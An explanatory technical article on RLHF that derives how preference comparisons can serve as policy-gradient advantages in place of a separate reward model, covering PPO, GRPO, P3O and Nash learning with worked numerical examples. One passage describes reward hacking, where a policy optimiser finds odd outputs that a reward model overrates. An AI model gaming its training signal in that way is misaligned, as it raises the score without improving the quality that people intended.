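# Training a policy on preference comparisons as advantages, without a separate reward model

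## What do the reward model and the advantage do in RLHF?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model, or another learning system, on people's judgments of its outputs. In the usual version, people compare outputs, a scoring network (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that its outputs score higher. Other methods omit the reward model and compute the adjustment directly from comparisons. The comparisons can come from people, a prompted general-purpose language model, or a model trained to compare, which is itself a learned evaluator. Whether training can do without a reward model depends on what the reward model contributes to each update. The absolute level of its scores is part of that contribution, but it ought to cancel before it reaches the language model.

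A small example helps. The prompt is a request to explain to a ten-year-old why the sky is blue, and the model has three possible answers. The simple answer explains that sunlight mixes all the colours and that air scatters the blue part most. The technical answer is also correct, but it goes on about Rayleigh scattering and inverse fourth powers. The ocean answer claims that the sky reflects the sea, which is false. The model produces them with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. Reinforcement learning calls such a distribution over outputs, one for each prompt, the policy, and the policy is what training changes. (A real model has astronomically many possible answers, but nothing below depends on there being three.)

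### From comparisons to scores

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained systems to play Atari games and control simulated robots, using a reward function fitted to a modest number of human judgments. They considered it too expensive to have a person grade every output, because such systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. With the reward function in place of the person, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment. They gave this feedback as comparisons instead of grades. A contractor watched two clips of a second or two each and picked the better one, which took three to five seconds. In some domains people found this easier than giving a number, and the comparisons were just as useful for learning what they wanted.

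*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used the approach to train models that summarise Reddit posts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended it to following instructions in general. The result was OpenAI's InstructGPT, whose pipeline is convenient to follow.

The process starts with supervised fine-tuning. Contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the team trained the language model GPT-3 to imitate them. For the blue-sky prompt, a contractor might have written something close to the simple answer. Imitation makes such answers more likely, but it provides no information about how much worse the other two are. The fine-tuned network is the starting model. The policy begins as a copy of it, and a second copy, usually called the reference policy, stays frozen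 for later use.

Next, the model writes several answers to each prompt and people rank them. InstructGPT's labelers ranked between four and nine answers at a time, across 33,000 prompts. Ranking nine answers produces 36 pairwise comparisons, but the pairs overlap heavily. When the team shuffled the pairs from all prompts into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. Putting all the pairs from each prompt in a single training example prevented this.

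The reward model takes a prompt $x$ and a single answer $y$ and returns a number $r(x,y)$. No labeler ever supplied such a number, so training needs an assumption about how hidden scores produce visible choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It makes the probability of preferring one answer a logistic function of the difference between the two scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

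Elo ratings in chess work in the same way, as Christiano and colleagues point out: the gap between two players' ratings gives an estimate of the chance that one beats the other. Fitting the reward model means choosing its parameters so that the choices people made come out as probable as possible. With $y_w$ for the preferred answer and $y_l$ for the rejected one, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

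This is still the default objective for reward modelling in RLHF, according to *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026).

Suppose labelers pick the simple answer over the technical one 73% of the time, and the technical one over the ocean one 88% of the time. Those rates correspond to score gaps of about 1 and 2, so scores of 2, 1 and −1 fit. The gap between the simple answer and the ocean answer must then be about 3, so the model predicts that labelers will pick the simple one about 95% of the time. If they actually split 70 to 30 on that pair, no three scores can reproduce all three rates, and the fitted scores can only approximate them.

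In practice, reward models predict human preferences imperfectly. Ouyang and colleagues split their labelers into groups and found that the reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices of labelers whose data they had trained on, and 69.6% of the choices of other labelers. Both figures are close to the 72.6% rate at which the labelers agreed with one another.

### Optimising against the scores

Fresh human labels play no part in the last stage. The policy answers new prompts (31,000 of them for InstructGPT), the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers likelier. The bare score is not quite what it maximises, however. Stiennon and colleagues write the full reward as

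$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\text{start}}$ the starting model. Averaged over the policy's answers, the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from the starting model, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. If training lifts the simple answer from a probability of 0.2 to 0.8, the logarithm is about 1.39. At $\beta = 0.1$ the answer then loses 0.14 of its score of 2.

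Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer, and it keeps the outputs close to those on which the reward model was trained. Keeping the outputs close guards against reward hacking, which means raising the training signal without improving the quality it is meant to measure. A reward model may give a strange answer a high score because its training data contained nothing like it, and an optimiser without the penalty is good at finding such answers.

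### The policy gradient, the baseline and the advantage

A policy gradient method moves the policy's parameters $\theta$ in the direction that raises expected reward. For a single prompt the expected reward is a sum over answers, each weighted by its probability, and the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \big].$$

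The algorithm can estimate the second form by sampling, which makes the computation practical. It draws an answer, finds the direction in parameter space that makes the answer more likely, and moves along it in proportion to the reward. If the reward is negative, it moves the opposite way. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert reduces the whole family of algorithms to these two factors, a direction and a scalar weight. The algorithms differ mainly in how they compute the weight and how they limit the size of the step.

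Raw reward is a poor choice of weight. Adding 10 to every score in the example gives 12, 11 and 9 and leaves the Bradley-Terry probabilities unchanged, but now even the ocean answer gets a strong upward push whenever the policy samples it. Over many samples, the average update is still correct, because better answers get stronger pushes and the probabilities must sum to one. But a real update uses only a handful of samples, so noise can easily outweigh that average.

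The remedy is to subtract a baseline $b(x)$ from the reward. The baseline may depend on the prompt but not on the sampled answer, and under that condition it leaves the expected gradient unchanged:

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, b(x)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] &= b(x) \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, \frac{\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)} \\
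&= b(x)\, \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b(x)\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.
\end{aligned}$$

Which baseline is best? Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, explain that almost the lowest possible variance comes from using the advantage as the weight. Its definition needs two other quantities. $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the total reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy $\pi$ from then on. $V^\pi(s)$ is the total reward to expect from $s$ when the policy chooses that action too. The advantage is the difference:

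$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s).$$

It is positive exactly when the action beats what the policy does on average in the same situation. If the whole answer counts as one action, $Q$ is just the answer's reward and $V$ is the policy's average reward on that prompt. For the blue-sky prompt $V = 0.2 \times 2 + 0.5 \times 1 + 0.3 \times (-1) = 0.6$. (The KL term is zero here, because the policy has not yet moved from the starting model.)

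| Answer | Probability | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.2 | 2 | +1.4 |
| Technical | 0.5 | 1 | +0.4 |
| Ocean | 0.3 | −1 | −1.6 |

The technical answer starts with a positive advantage, so the first updates favour it even though a better answer exists. Suppose training then brings the probabilities to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The average score is now 1.4, so the technical answer, which still scores 1, has an advantage of −0.4. An advantage is always relative to a particular policy, so it goes out of date as the policy improves.

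### Estimating the advantage: PPO and GRPO

The value 0.6 came from summing over every possible answer. This is impossible for a real language model, so the algorithm has to estimate the value.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm used to train both the summarisation models and InstructGPT, trains a second network, the critic, for this purpose. PPO treats each token (a word or piece of a word) as an action and the prompt plus the text so far as the state. In each state, the critic predicts the reward still to come. Suppose the policy writes that the sky is blue because it "reflects", and the critic's prediction drops from 0.6 to −0.5 at that word. The change of −1.1 is an estimate of that token's advantage, and it is available before the answer is finished.

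Such an estimate is accurate only if the critic is. Waiting for the final reward and subtracting the critic's earlier prediction removes the bias from critic errors, but the result is noisier. Generalized advantage estimation, from Schulman and colleagues, blends the two in proportions set by a parameter $\lambda$. PPO also clips each update, so that once a token's probability has changed by more than a set fraction in the favoured direction, changing it further does not improve the objective. The clipping is separate from the advantage. *OR Else* (2026) points out that the advantage estimator and the policy loss are also separable design choices in GRPO, PPO's successor.

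A critic is expensive. In the experiments of Stiennon and colleagues it was as large as the policy and the reward model. It is also hard to train well, according to *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, because the reward model usually scores only the last token while the critic has to be accurate at every one. The report's alternative is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The policy writes a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt, the reward model scores each of them, and the group supplies the baseline:

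$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Every token of answer $i$ gets the same advantage. Suppose the four samples for the blue-sky prompt are one simple answer, two technical ones and one ocean answer, with scores of 2, 1, 1 and −1. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 1.09, so the advantages are roughly 1.15, 0.23, 0.23 and −1.61. The mean of four samples is only a crude estimate of the true average, 0.6. DeepSeek sampled 64 answers per question.

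The group mean includes the candidate's own reward, so it is not strictly a baseline in the sense of the proof above. This matters little, because Lambert shows that subtracting the group mean is the same, up to a constant factor, as subtracting the mean of the other answers, which is a proper baseline. Dividing by the standard deviation is more of a problem, because it gives extra weight to prompts on which all the answers score nearly alike.

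GRPO removes the critic but keeps the reward model. In the algorithm as *DeepSeekMath* sets it out, the reward model is one of the inputs and supplies the score $r_i$ for every sampled answer. One variant in that paper also keeps training the reward model on the policy's latest outputs. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), on a general-purpose model, likewise drops the critic and derives the advantage from the group's rewards. *OR Else*, two years later, defines the group-relative advantage from reward-model scores and lists critic training and storage as the savings.

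Some of the confusion probably comes from mathematics and programming, where GRPO is popular. A reward model is often unnecessary there because a program can check the answer, and PPO could use the same program. No such program exists for the blue-sky prompt, so GRPO needs a scorer as much as PPO does.

### Only differences count

*Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) calls two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a quantity $\delta(x)$ that depends on the prompt alone. Equivalent functions give the same difference in reward between any two answers to the same prompt, and therefore the same Bradley-Terry loss, so no amount of comparison data can tell them apart. Earlier teams had already run into this in practice and set the zero point by convention. Christiano and colleagues rescaled their rewards to average zero because the position of the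 rewards was "underdetermined". Stiennon and colleagues shifted theirs so that the human-written summaries in the dataset averaged zero, and Ouyang and colleagues did the same with their labelers' demonstrations.

The exact policy gradient does not depend on $\delta(x)$ either. Writing $V$ out as an average over answers $y'$ from the same policy gives

$$A(x,y) = r(x,y) - \sum_{y'} \pi(y' \mid x)\, r(x,y') = \sum_{y'} \pi(y' \mid x)\,\big[r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big].$$

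The advantage of an answer is its average margin over another answer from the same policy. The simple answer scores 1 higher than the technical one and 3 higher than the ocean one, so its advantage is $0.5 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 3 = 1.4$, as in the table.

PPO loses this property in practice because its critic has to learn the level of the scores. Until the critic has learned $\delta(x)$, the part it hasn't learned remains in the advantage. Wu and colleagues prove that two equivalent reward functions can lead PPO to different updates when the critic starts from the same initial state, and they list this as one cause of PPO's instability. Their own algorithm still uses a reward model to score two sampled answers, but it weights each update by the difference between the scores, so it doesn't need a critic.

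RLHF computes the advantage indirectly. People choose the better of two answers, the reward model turns their choices into scores with an arbitrary zero, and subtracting a critic's estimate or a group average then removes the scores' baseline level. The advantage can instead come from comparing the sampled answer with another answer to the same prompt, without an intermediate score.

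## How can a comparison with a reference output replace a reward score?

Suppose the policy generates two answers to the same prompt and a judge, human or machine, picks the better one. The first answer is the candidate, which training will reinforce or discourage, and the second is the reference. The judge's choice can serve directly as the weight in the policy gradient, without a reward score. When the reference comes from the policy itself, as it does here, the baseline is known in advance.

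### Win probability minus one half

Write $P(y \succ y' \mid x)$ for the probability that the judge prefers $y$ to $y'$. The derivation needs one assumption, that the judge always picks one of the two and that the order of presentation makes no difference:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) + P(y' \succ y \mid x) = 1.$$

An answer therefore beats an identical copy of itself half the time. A candidate's win rate against the policy is its average over all the references the policy might produce:

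$$W_\pi(x,y) = \sum_{y'} \pi(y' \mid x)\, P(y \succ y' \mid x).$$

Now average over candidates as well. Both answers come from the same distribution, so swapping their names leaves the double sum unchanged:

$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, W_\pi(x,y) = \frac12 \sum_{y,y'} \pi(y \mid x)\,\pi(y' \mid x)\,\big[P(y \succ y' \mid x) + P(y' \succ y \mid x)\big] = \frac12.$$

If the win rate is the reward, the policy's average reward is exactly 1/2 on every prompt, however good or bad the policy is. The advantage is then

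$$A(x,y) = W_\pi(x,y) - \tfrac12.$$

PPO and GRPO have to estimate the average reward, but here it is known. This kind of weight comes from comparisons instead of reward-model scores and is called a preference advantage.

The opponent has to stay frozen during the update. If it changed along with the policy, the win rate would be 1/2 whatever the parameters were, and the gradient would be zero. So the algorithm asks how to beat a copy of the current policy, takes a step, and then makes a new copy. Yu (2026), in *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, proves that comparing sampled answers with one another gives exactly this gradient on average. (Yu counts a win as +1 and a loss as −1, which doubles every number.)

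Real judges often favour whichever answer they see first, which violates the assumption. Yu shows that randomizing the order of the answers fixes most of this problem. The bias is then uncorrelated with the candidate, so it adds noise to the update without changing its average direction.

The derivation never mentions hidden scores, and it would go through even if people preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, use it for that reason. Their goal is a minimax winner, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Their update for a candidate $y$ and a reference $y'$ is

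$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\Big(P(y \succ y' \mid x) - \tfrac12 - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}\Big).$$

The last term is the usual KL penalty. In the experiments, $P$ came from a network trained on human comparisons, so the method replaced the reward model with another learned evaluator.

### Probabilities and log-odds

How does this advantage compare with the one that a reward model would give? If the Bradley-Terry model holds, inverting its logistic function recovers the score difference:

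$$\log \frac{P(y \succ y' \mid x)}{1 - P(y \succ y' \mid x)} = r(x,y) - r(x,y').$$

The left-hand side is the log-odds of a win. Averaging the right-hand side over references from the policy gives $r(x,y) - V(x)$, the ordinary reward advantage. So comparisons can reproduce what RLHF computes if the algorithm converts each probability to log-odds before averaging.

Suppose a user asks for a short apology to a neighbour after a loud party. The policy can produce a warm, a stiff or a grudging note, with hidden scores of 2, 1 and 0. It produces them with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, so the average score is 0.7. A note wins a comparison with probability 0.73 if its score is 1 higher than the other note's, and 0.88 if it is 2 higher. The warm note's win rate against a note sampled from the policy is then $0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.73 + 0.5 \times 0.88 \approx 0.76$.

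| Note | Probability | Hidden score | Reward advantage | Win rate | Win-rate advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | 0.2 | 2 | +1.3 | 0.76 | +0.26 |
| Stiff | 0.3 | 1 | +0.3 | 0.57 | +0.07 |
| Grudging | 0.5 | 0 | −0.7 | 0.35 | −0.15 |

Both sets of advantages average to zero under the policy, apart from rounding. The warm note's average log-odds are $0.3 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 2 = 1.3$, as they should be. Taking the log-odds of its average win rate instead gives only 1.15, so the order of the two steps matters.

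In this example, the two signals are nearly proportional. For small score gaps, the win probability minus 1/2 is about a quarter of the gap, and a constant factor only changes the size of the step. The signals stop being proportional for large gaps because the win probability levels off near 0 or 1. It rises by 0.15 when the gap grows from 1 to 2, but by only 0.004 when the gap grows from 5 to 6.

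Suppose the warm note is good enough to score 6. The average score rises to 1.5, and the stiff note's reward advantage falls from +0.3 to −0.5. Its win-rate advantage falls only to +0.02, because it was already losing most of its comparisons with the warm note. Training on the reward advantage would now make the stiff note less likely, while training on the win-rate advantage would still make it slightly more likely, even though both reflect the same judges' preferences.

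Whether training should follow the score gap or the bounded comparison signal depends on whether the size of the gap means anything. A Bradley-Terry gap of 6 means that judges choose the better note 99.75% of the time. The gap measures how reliably judges agree, and people can agree almost unanimously about a trivial difference such as a spelling mistake. In such a case the bounded signal seems more sensible. But a comparison treats a narrow loss and a disaster the same. Yu gives the example of a choice between a certain reward of 0 and a gamble that yields 1 with probability 0.9 and −20 otherwise. The gamble wins 90% of the comparisons, so the comparison update favours it, although its average reward is −1.1.

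Munos and colleagues show that the two objectives can pick different policies even when the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly. In their example, three answers have scores of 0, 2.20 and 0.69. Without constraints, both objectives favor always giving the second answer. But if the policy must produce the first answer exactly twice as often as the second, it gets the highest average score, 0.73, by giving the first answer two thirds of the time and the second one third. Always giving the third answer has an average score of only 0.69, yet it beats that mixture in 50 comparisons out of 99. This tiny margin proves that the objectives can differ but doesn't show how much they usually differ. The constraint is less artificial than it looks, because a KL penalty can impose roughly the same one.

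In practice, a win rate is also easier to estimate, because single verdicts are enough. Log-odds require either a judge that reports calibrated probabilities or many verdicts on the same pair, because a single verdict corresponds to a probability of 0 or 1, whose log-odds are infinite.

Perhaps for that reason, win rates also appear in methods that do not take a plain policy gradient step. *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* (2025) describes self-play in which the win rate against the current policy is the reward for that round. *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024) multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with its win rate, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, gives the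 version that first subtracts 1/2 from the win rate. For the three notes, with a learning rate of 1, the factors in this version are about 1.30, 1.07 and 0.86. The new probabilities sum to 1.01 before rescaling, so subtracting 1/2 leaves little rescaling to do.

### What changes with a fixed reference

Many prompts already have a reference answer, such as a contractor's demonstration or an output of the starting model. Comparing every candidate with that answer would avoid generating a second one. Suppose the grudging note is the reference. The warm note beats it 88% of the time, the stiff note 73%, and another copy of the grudging note 50%. The mean win rate, weighted by the policy's probabilities, is about 0.65.

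| Note | Win probability against the grudging note | Minus 1/2 | Minus the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | 0.88 | +0.38 | +0.24 |
| Stiff | 0.73 | +0.23 | +0.09 |
| Grudging | 0.50 | 0 | −0.15 |

Subtracting 1/2 still gives an unbiased gradient estimate for the objective of beating the grudging note, because 1/2 doesn't depend on the candidate. But the weights now average +0.15 instead of zero, and none is negative.

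Lambert explains that a weight of zero means no update, which is appropriate for an answer that is exactly average. Here the worst note gets a weight of zero. Sampling it causes no update, so its probability falls only because samples of the other two notes raise theirs. The problem grows with training. Once the probabilities reach 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, the mean win probability against the grudging note is 0.84. The stiff note is now well below average, but it still gets a weight of +0.23, whereas with references from the current policy it would get −0.17. The obvious remedy is to subtract an estimate of the mean instead of 1/2, but this brings back the estimation problem that sampling the reference from the policy had avoided.

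A baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged, so *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against treating it as a penalty or an extra reward. However, a baseline can still affect which action the policy settles on over a whole training run. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) analyses natural policy gradient, a variant that rescales the gradient, with one sampled action per step. If all rewards are positive and there is no baseline, the policy has some chance of settling permanently on a worse action. Each time that action is sampled, it becomes more likely to be sampled again, so after a chance run of such samples the best action may never come up again. With the average reward as the baseline, the policy reaches the best action with probability one.

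The baseline helps by making the updates less aggressive. Variance does not explain the difference, because in this setting it is unbounded with or without the baseline. The proof does not cover large language models or PPO, whose clipping also limits the size of updates. Still, it gives a reason to centre win probabilities against a fixed reference, since the raw values are all positive.

A fixed reference also changes the objective if the signal is a probability. If the signal is the log-odds under Bradley-Terry, the reference subtracts the same number, $r(x,y_{\text{ref}})$, from every candidate's score, so the best policy stays the same. But when the signal is a probability, a weak reference shrinks the differences between good answers. Against a reference that scores −4, the three notes would win 99.8%, 99.3% and 98.2% of the time, so the warm note and the stiff one would receive nearly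 the same signal. References from the current policy improve along with the candidates, which keeps the comparisons informative for longer.

The reference output can also come from a mixture of the current policy and a fixed one. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) describes a single parameter that sets the mixture, from 0 (only the current policy) to 1 (only the fixed policy). Munos and colleagues tried several settings on summaries of Reddit posts, with the starting model as the fixed policy. They prompted PaLM 2 Large, a general-purpose model, to compare the summaries.

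The policy trained against itself beat the starting model 98.3% of the time. The policy trained to beat the starting model did so 94.3% of the time, and it lost to the self-trained policy in 79% of their direct comparisons. Saturation may partly explain this. Mixtures close to self-play did better still. With the mixing parameter at 0.125, the policy beat the self-trained one 59% of the time. Munos and colleagues used the same settings for all these runs, so the exact ranking is somewhat uncertain.

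### How noisy is a single verdict?

So far the win rate has been an exact average, but in training the algorithm may get only one reference and one verdict. The weight is then +1/2 for a win and −1/2 for a loss. For the stiff note, the correct weight is +0.07, but a single comparison gives +0.5 in 57% of cases and −0.5 in the other 43%. The standard deviation is about 0.5, seven times the correct weight, so it would take around 50 comparisons to bring the standard error down to 0.07. For the warm note, three comparisons are enough to bring the standard error down to the size of its weight.

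Most of this noise comes from the verdict rather than the choice of reference. If the judge reported its exact win probability for each pair, the standard deviation for the stiff note would fall from 0.5 to 0.18, and seven comparisons would give as precise an estimate as 50 do now. A well-calibrated preference model therefore has an advantage over a person who gives one verdict per pair.

Munos and colleagues point out that a single human verdict can replace $P(y \succ y' \mid x)$ in their update without changing the update on average. This avoids any errors a preference model has learned, but people must be available to judge each pair as soon as the policy has written it.

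Yu shows that if a judge reverses a fraction $\varepsilon$ of verdicts at random, the average update is multiplied by $1 - 2\varepsilon$, while the noise per verdict does not shrink. Reversing a quarter of the verdicts therefore halves the average update, and the stiff note needs about 200 comparisons instead of 50. Reversals do much less harm when they occur mainly between nearly equal answers, because clear comparisons keep almost their full weight.

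A policy can still learn from single verdicts, because each update averages over many prompts and doesn't need an accurate advantage for any one answer. But how we allocate a fixed number of comparisons can matter a good deal. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, Yu compared runs of the policy with one another, using the simulator's reward to decide the winners. Comparing each run with just one other at every time step used about 15% of all possible comparisons and kept 81% of the final performance. Comparing every pair of runs at every tenth step used about 10% and kept 99%. On LunarLander, a simpler landing task, both schemes kept nearly all of the performance.

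One economy costs no extra judgments. If both answers come from the current policy, each can be the reference for the other. Let $z$ be 1 if the judge picks $y$ and 0 if it picks $y'$. The preferred answer gets a weight of +1/2 and the other −1/2, so the combined update is

$$\big(z - \tfrac12\big)\, \nabla_\theta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y' \mid x)}.$$

In *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) analyse this update together with a KL penalty. They find that, apart from a constant factor and clipping, it has the same gradient as the online version of Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), which trains the policy by minimising a squared-error loss on pairs of answers.

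### P3O and the use of score differences

An earlier algorithm had the same form, with a score difference where the verdict now stands. Wu and colleagues introduced Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization (P3O) in 2023. It replaces the average margin over other answers from the policy with the margin over a single one, $r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$. Exchanging the two answers and averaging the results gives

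$$\nabla_\theta J = \frac12\, \mathbb{E}_{y_1, y_2 \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)\, \nabla_\theta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x)}\Big].$$

This equals the ordinary gradient exactly, and a second sample replaces the critic. If the policy writes a warm note and a grudging one, the weight is 2, while a warm note and a stiff one give a weight of 1. A comparison that recorded only that the warm note was better would give both pairs the same weight. In practice, P3O reuses answers from a slightly older policy, corrects for the change in their probabilities, and clips large updates as PPO does.

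Adding the same amount to every score for a prompt leaves all preferences unchanged. It also leaves P3O's updates unchanged, because the weight is a difference. Such a shift can change PPO's updates until the critic has learned it. Until then, the shift enters the advantage of every token in the answer, though it normally gets smaller towards the start of the answer, at a rate set by PPO's parameter $\lambda$ and the discount on future rewards.

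This establishes a source of instability, but not how much it harms a full training run. GRPO, which came later, is also unaffected by the shift, because the group mean it subtracts from each score contains the same shift.

Wu and colleagues tested P3O on summarising Reddit posts and answering questions from Anthropic's dialogue dataset *Helpful and Harmless*, using policies of up to 6 billion parameters. They compared it with PPO and with an online version of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which normally fits the policy to a fixed set of preference pairs. For all three, they used the learning rate that worked best for PPO. They also doubled PPO's batch size so that each algorithm trained on the same number of answers, even though P3O used half as many prompts.

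On summarisation, P3O reached almost the same top reward as the others while staying closer to the starting model. At equal reward, DPO's KL divergence was 25% higher. On the dialogue data, P3O's rewards were higher by 0.1 to 0.3. For direct comparisons on that dataset, Wu and colleagues took the highest-reward version of each policy:

| Method | Reward-model score | KL divergence from starting model | Average length in tokens |
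|---|---|---|---|
| P3O | −0.302 | 9.83 | 80 |
| Online DPO | −0.298 | 12.01 | 89 |
| PPO | −0.613 | 7.02 | 109 |
| Starting model | −1.195 | 0 | 113 |

GPT-4, prompted to pick the more helpful of two answers, picked P3O's over PPO's 57.0% of the time and over the starting model's 69.3% of the time. DPO had a marginally higher score than P3O, but GPT-4 picked DPO's answer in only 45.4% of their comparisons. The comparison with PPO does not isolate the effect of reward shifts, because P3O and PPO also differ in whether they use a critic and whether they treat an answer as one action or many. The PPO policy in the table had also moved less far from the starting model than the P3O policy, so the 57.0% win rate was not measured at equal KL divergence.

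The P3O experiments all used a learned reward model. This 6-billion-parameter network, trained beforehand on human comparisons, scored every answer that P3O produced and also supplied the preferences for online DPO. The experiments therefore support the claim that a policy gradient requires only differences between scores, but they don't show that training works without a model to produce the scores. Replacing $r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$ with a judge's verdict removes the reward model, but the verdict gives only the direction of the difference, and the policy is then trained to increase its win rate instead of its average score.

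## What does this remove from the training pipeline, and what does it need instead?

PPO-based RLHF runs four networks during training: the policy, the frozen starting model, the reward model and the critic. A policy gradient that uses comparisons needs only the policy and the starting model, plus something to compare responses. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) also uses only those two networks and, in its original form, needs no new feedback during training.

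| Approach | Policy | Starting model | Reward model | Critic | Training stages after supervised fine-tuning | Feedback while the policy trains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-based RLHF | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Reward model, then policy and critic | Scores for new outputs |
| GRPO with a reward model | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Reward model, then policy | Scores for new outputs |
| Comparison-based policy gradient | Yes | Yes | No | No | Policy (after a preference model, if the method uses one) | Comparisons of new outputs |
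| DPO | Yes | Yes | No | No | Policy | None (stored comparisons only) |

GRPO has already removed the critic. Measured against GRPO, then, the reward model is all that comparisons can save.

### What goes

Using preference comparisons as advantages removes the stage in which the team fits a reward model to a set of comparisons and chooses a version of it before training the policy.

Removing the reward model also frees the memory that held its weights. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a policy and a reward model with 8 billion parameters each. At 16 bits per parameter, a reward model of that size takes up 16 gigabytes. The memory saving disappears if a larger model makes the comparisons.

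The scale of the reward scores no longer matters. RLHF balances the reward against the KL penalty, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving $\beta$, and a team that retrains its reward model may have to tune $\beta$ again. A win probability minus 1/2 always lies between −1/2 and +1/2, although an overconfident judge can still push it toward the ends of that range.

Finally, dropping the reward model removes its errors on outputs unlike its training data, which is probably the most valuable change. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, point out that the reward model learns from outputs of an earlier model but has to score a policy that changes at every step. Retraining it along the way complicates the pipeline and raises the cost. They trained two policies on pairs of fresh outputs. The general-purpose model PaLM 2 Large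 compared the pairs for one policy, and a reward model trained on PaLM 2 Large's feedback ranked them for the other. With Gemini Pro as the judge, the policy trained with the reward model won fewer than 30% of the direct comparisons. The reward model may have been a poor copy of PaLM 2 Large from the start, so it's unclear how much of the gap came from the policy drifting away from the reward model's training data.

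Training no longer depends on one fixed set of old comparisons, but the judge is also a neural network and makes its own mistakes on strange outputs.

### Where the comparisons come from

The algorithm instead needs comparisons throughout training, each between outputs the policy has just generated. Guo and colleagues found that a policy's behaviour changed visibly after about 2,000 training steps. At 128 pairs per step, reaching that point takes about 256,000 comparisons.

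If people make the comparisons, there is no reward model in any sense, because no network evaluates anything. But at one minute per comparison, 256,000 comparisons would take people about 4,300 hours, and training would have to pause at every step until they had made 128 of them. Guo and colleagues call human feedback at this rate "prohibitively expensive".

*Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (Zhang and Ying, 2024) shows that a policy gradient can work from human comparisons alone. The algorithm nudges the policy's parameters in a random direction, generates one output with the old parameters and one with the new, and collects $M$ human votes on which is better. An assumed preference model, such as Bradley-Terry, converts the share of votes into an estimate of how much the nudge helped. The algorithm then moves the parameters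 along that direction in proportion to the estimate. Zhang and Ying prove that this converges, but one term in their error bound grows roughly as $d^2/\sqrt{M}$, where $d$ is the number of parameters. Doubling the size of the network requires about sixteen times as many votes per pair to keep the same guarantee. This is an upper bound, so the algorithm may need far fewer votes in practice, but the bound gives no assurance that the method is practical for a network with billions of parameters.

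A prompted judge removes the wait for comparisons. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) calls such a judge "off-the-shelf", meaning a model trained for general use but not fine-tuned for the task. Its prompt presents two answers and ends so that the next token should be "1" or "2". Rescaling the model's probabilities for those two tokens to sum to one gives a win probability rather than just a choice of answer.

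*Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) uses a prompted judge to train agents that call software tools. The judge reads two complete records of the agent's behaviour and picks the safer one, or declares a tie. An earlier option was to label each record as appropriate or inappropriate. But all the records in a group often get the same label, which makes every GRPO advantage zero, so the policy learns nothing from that group.

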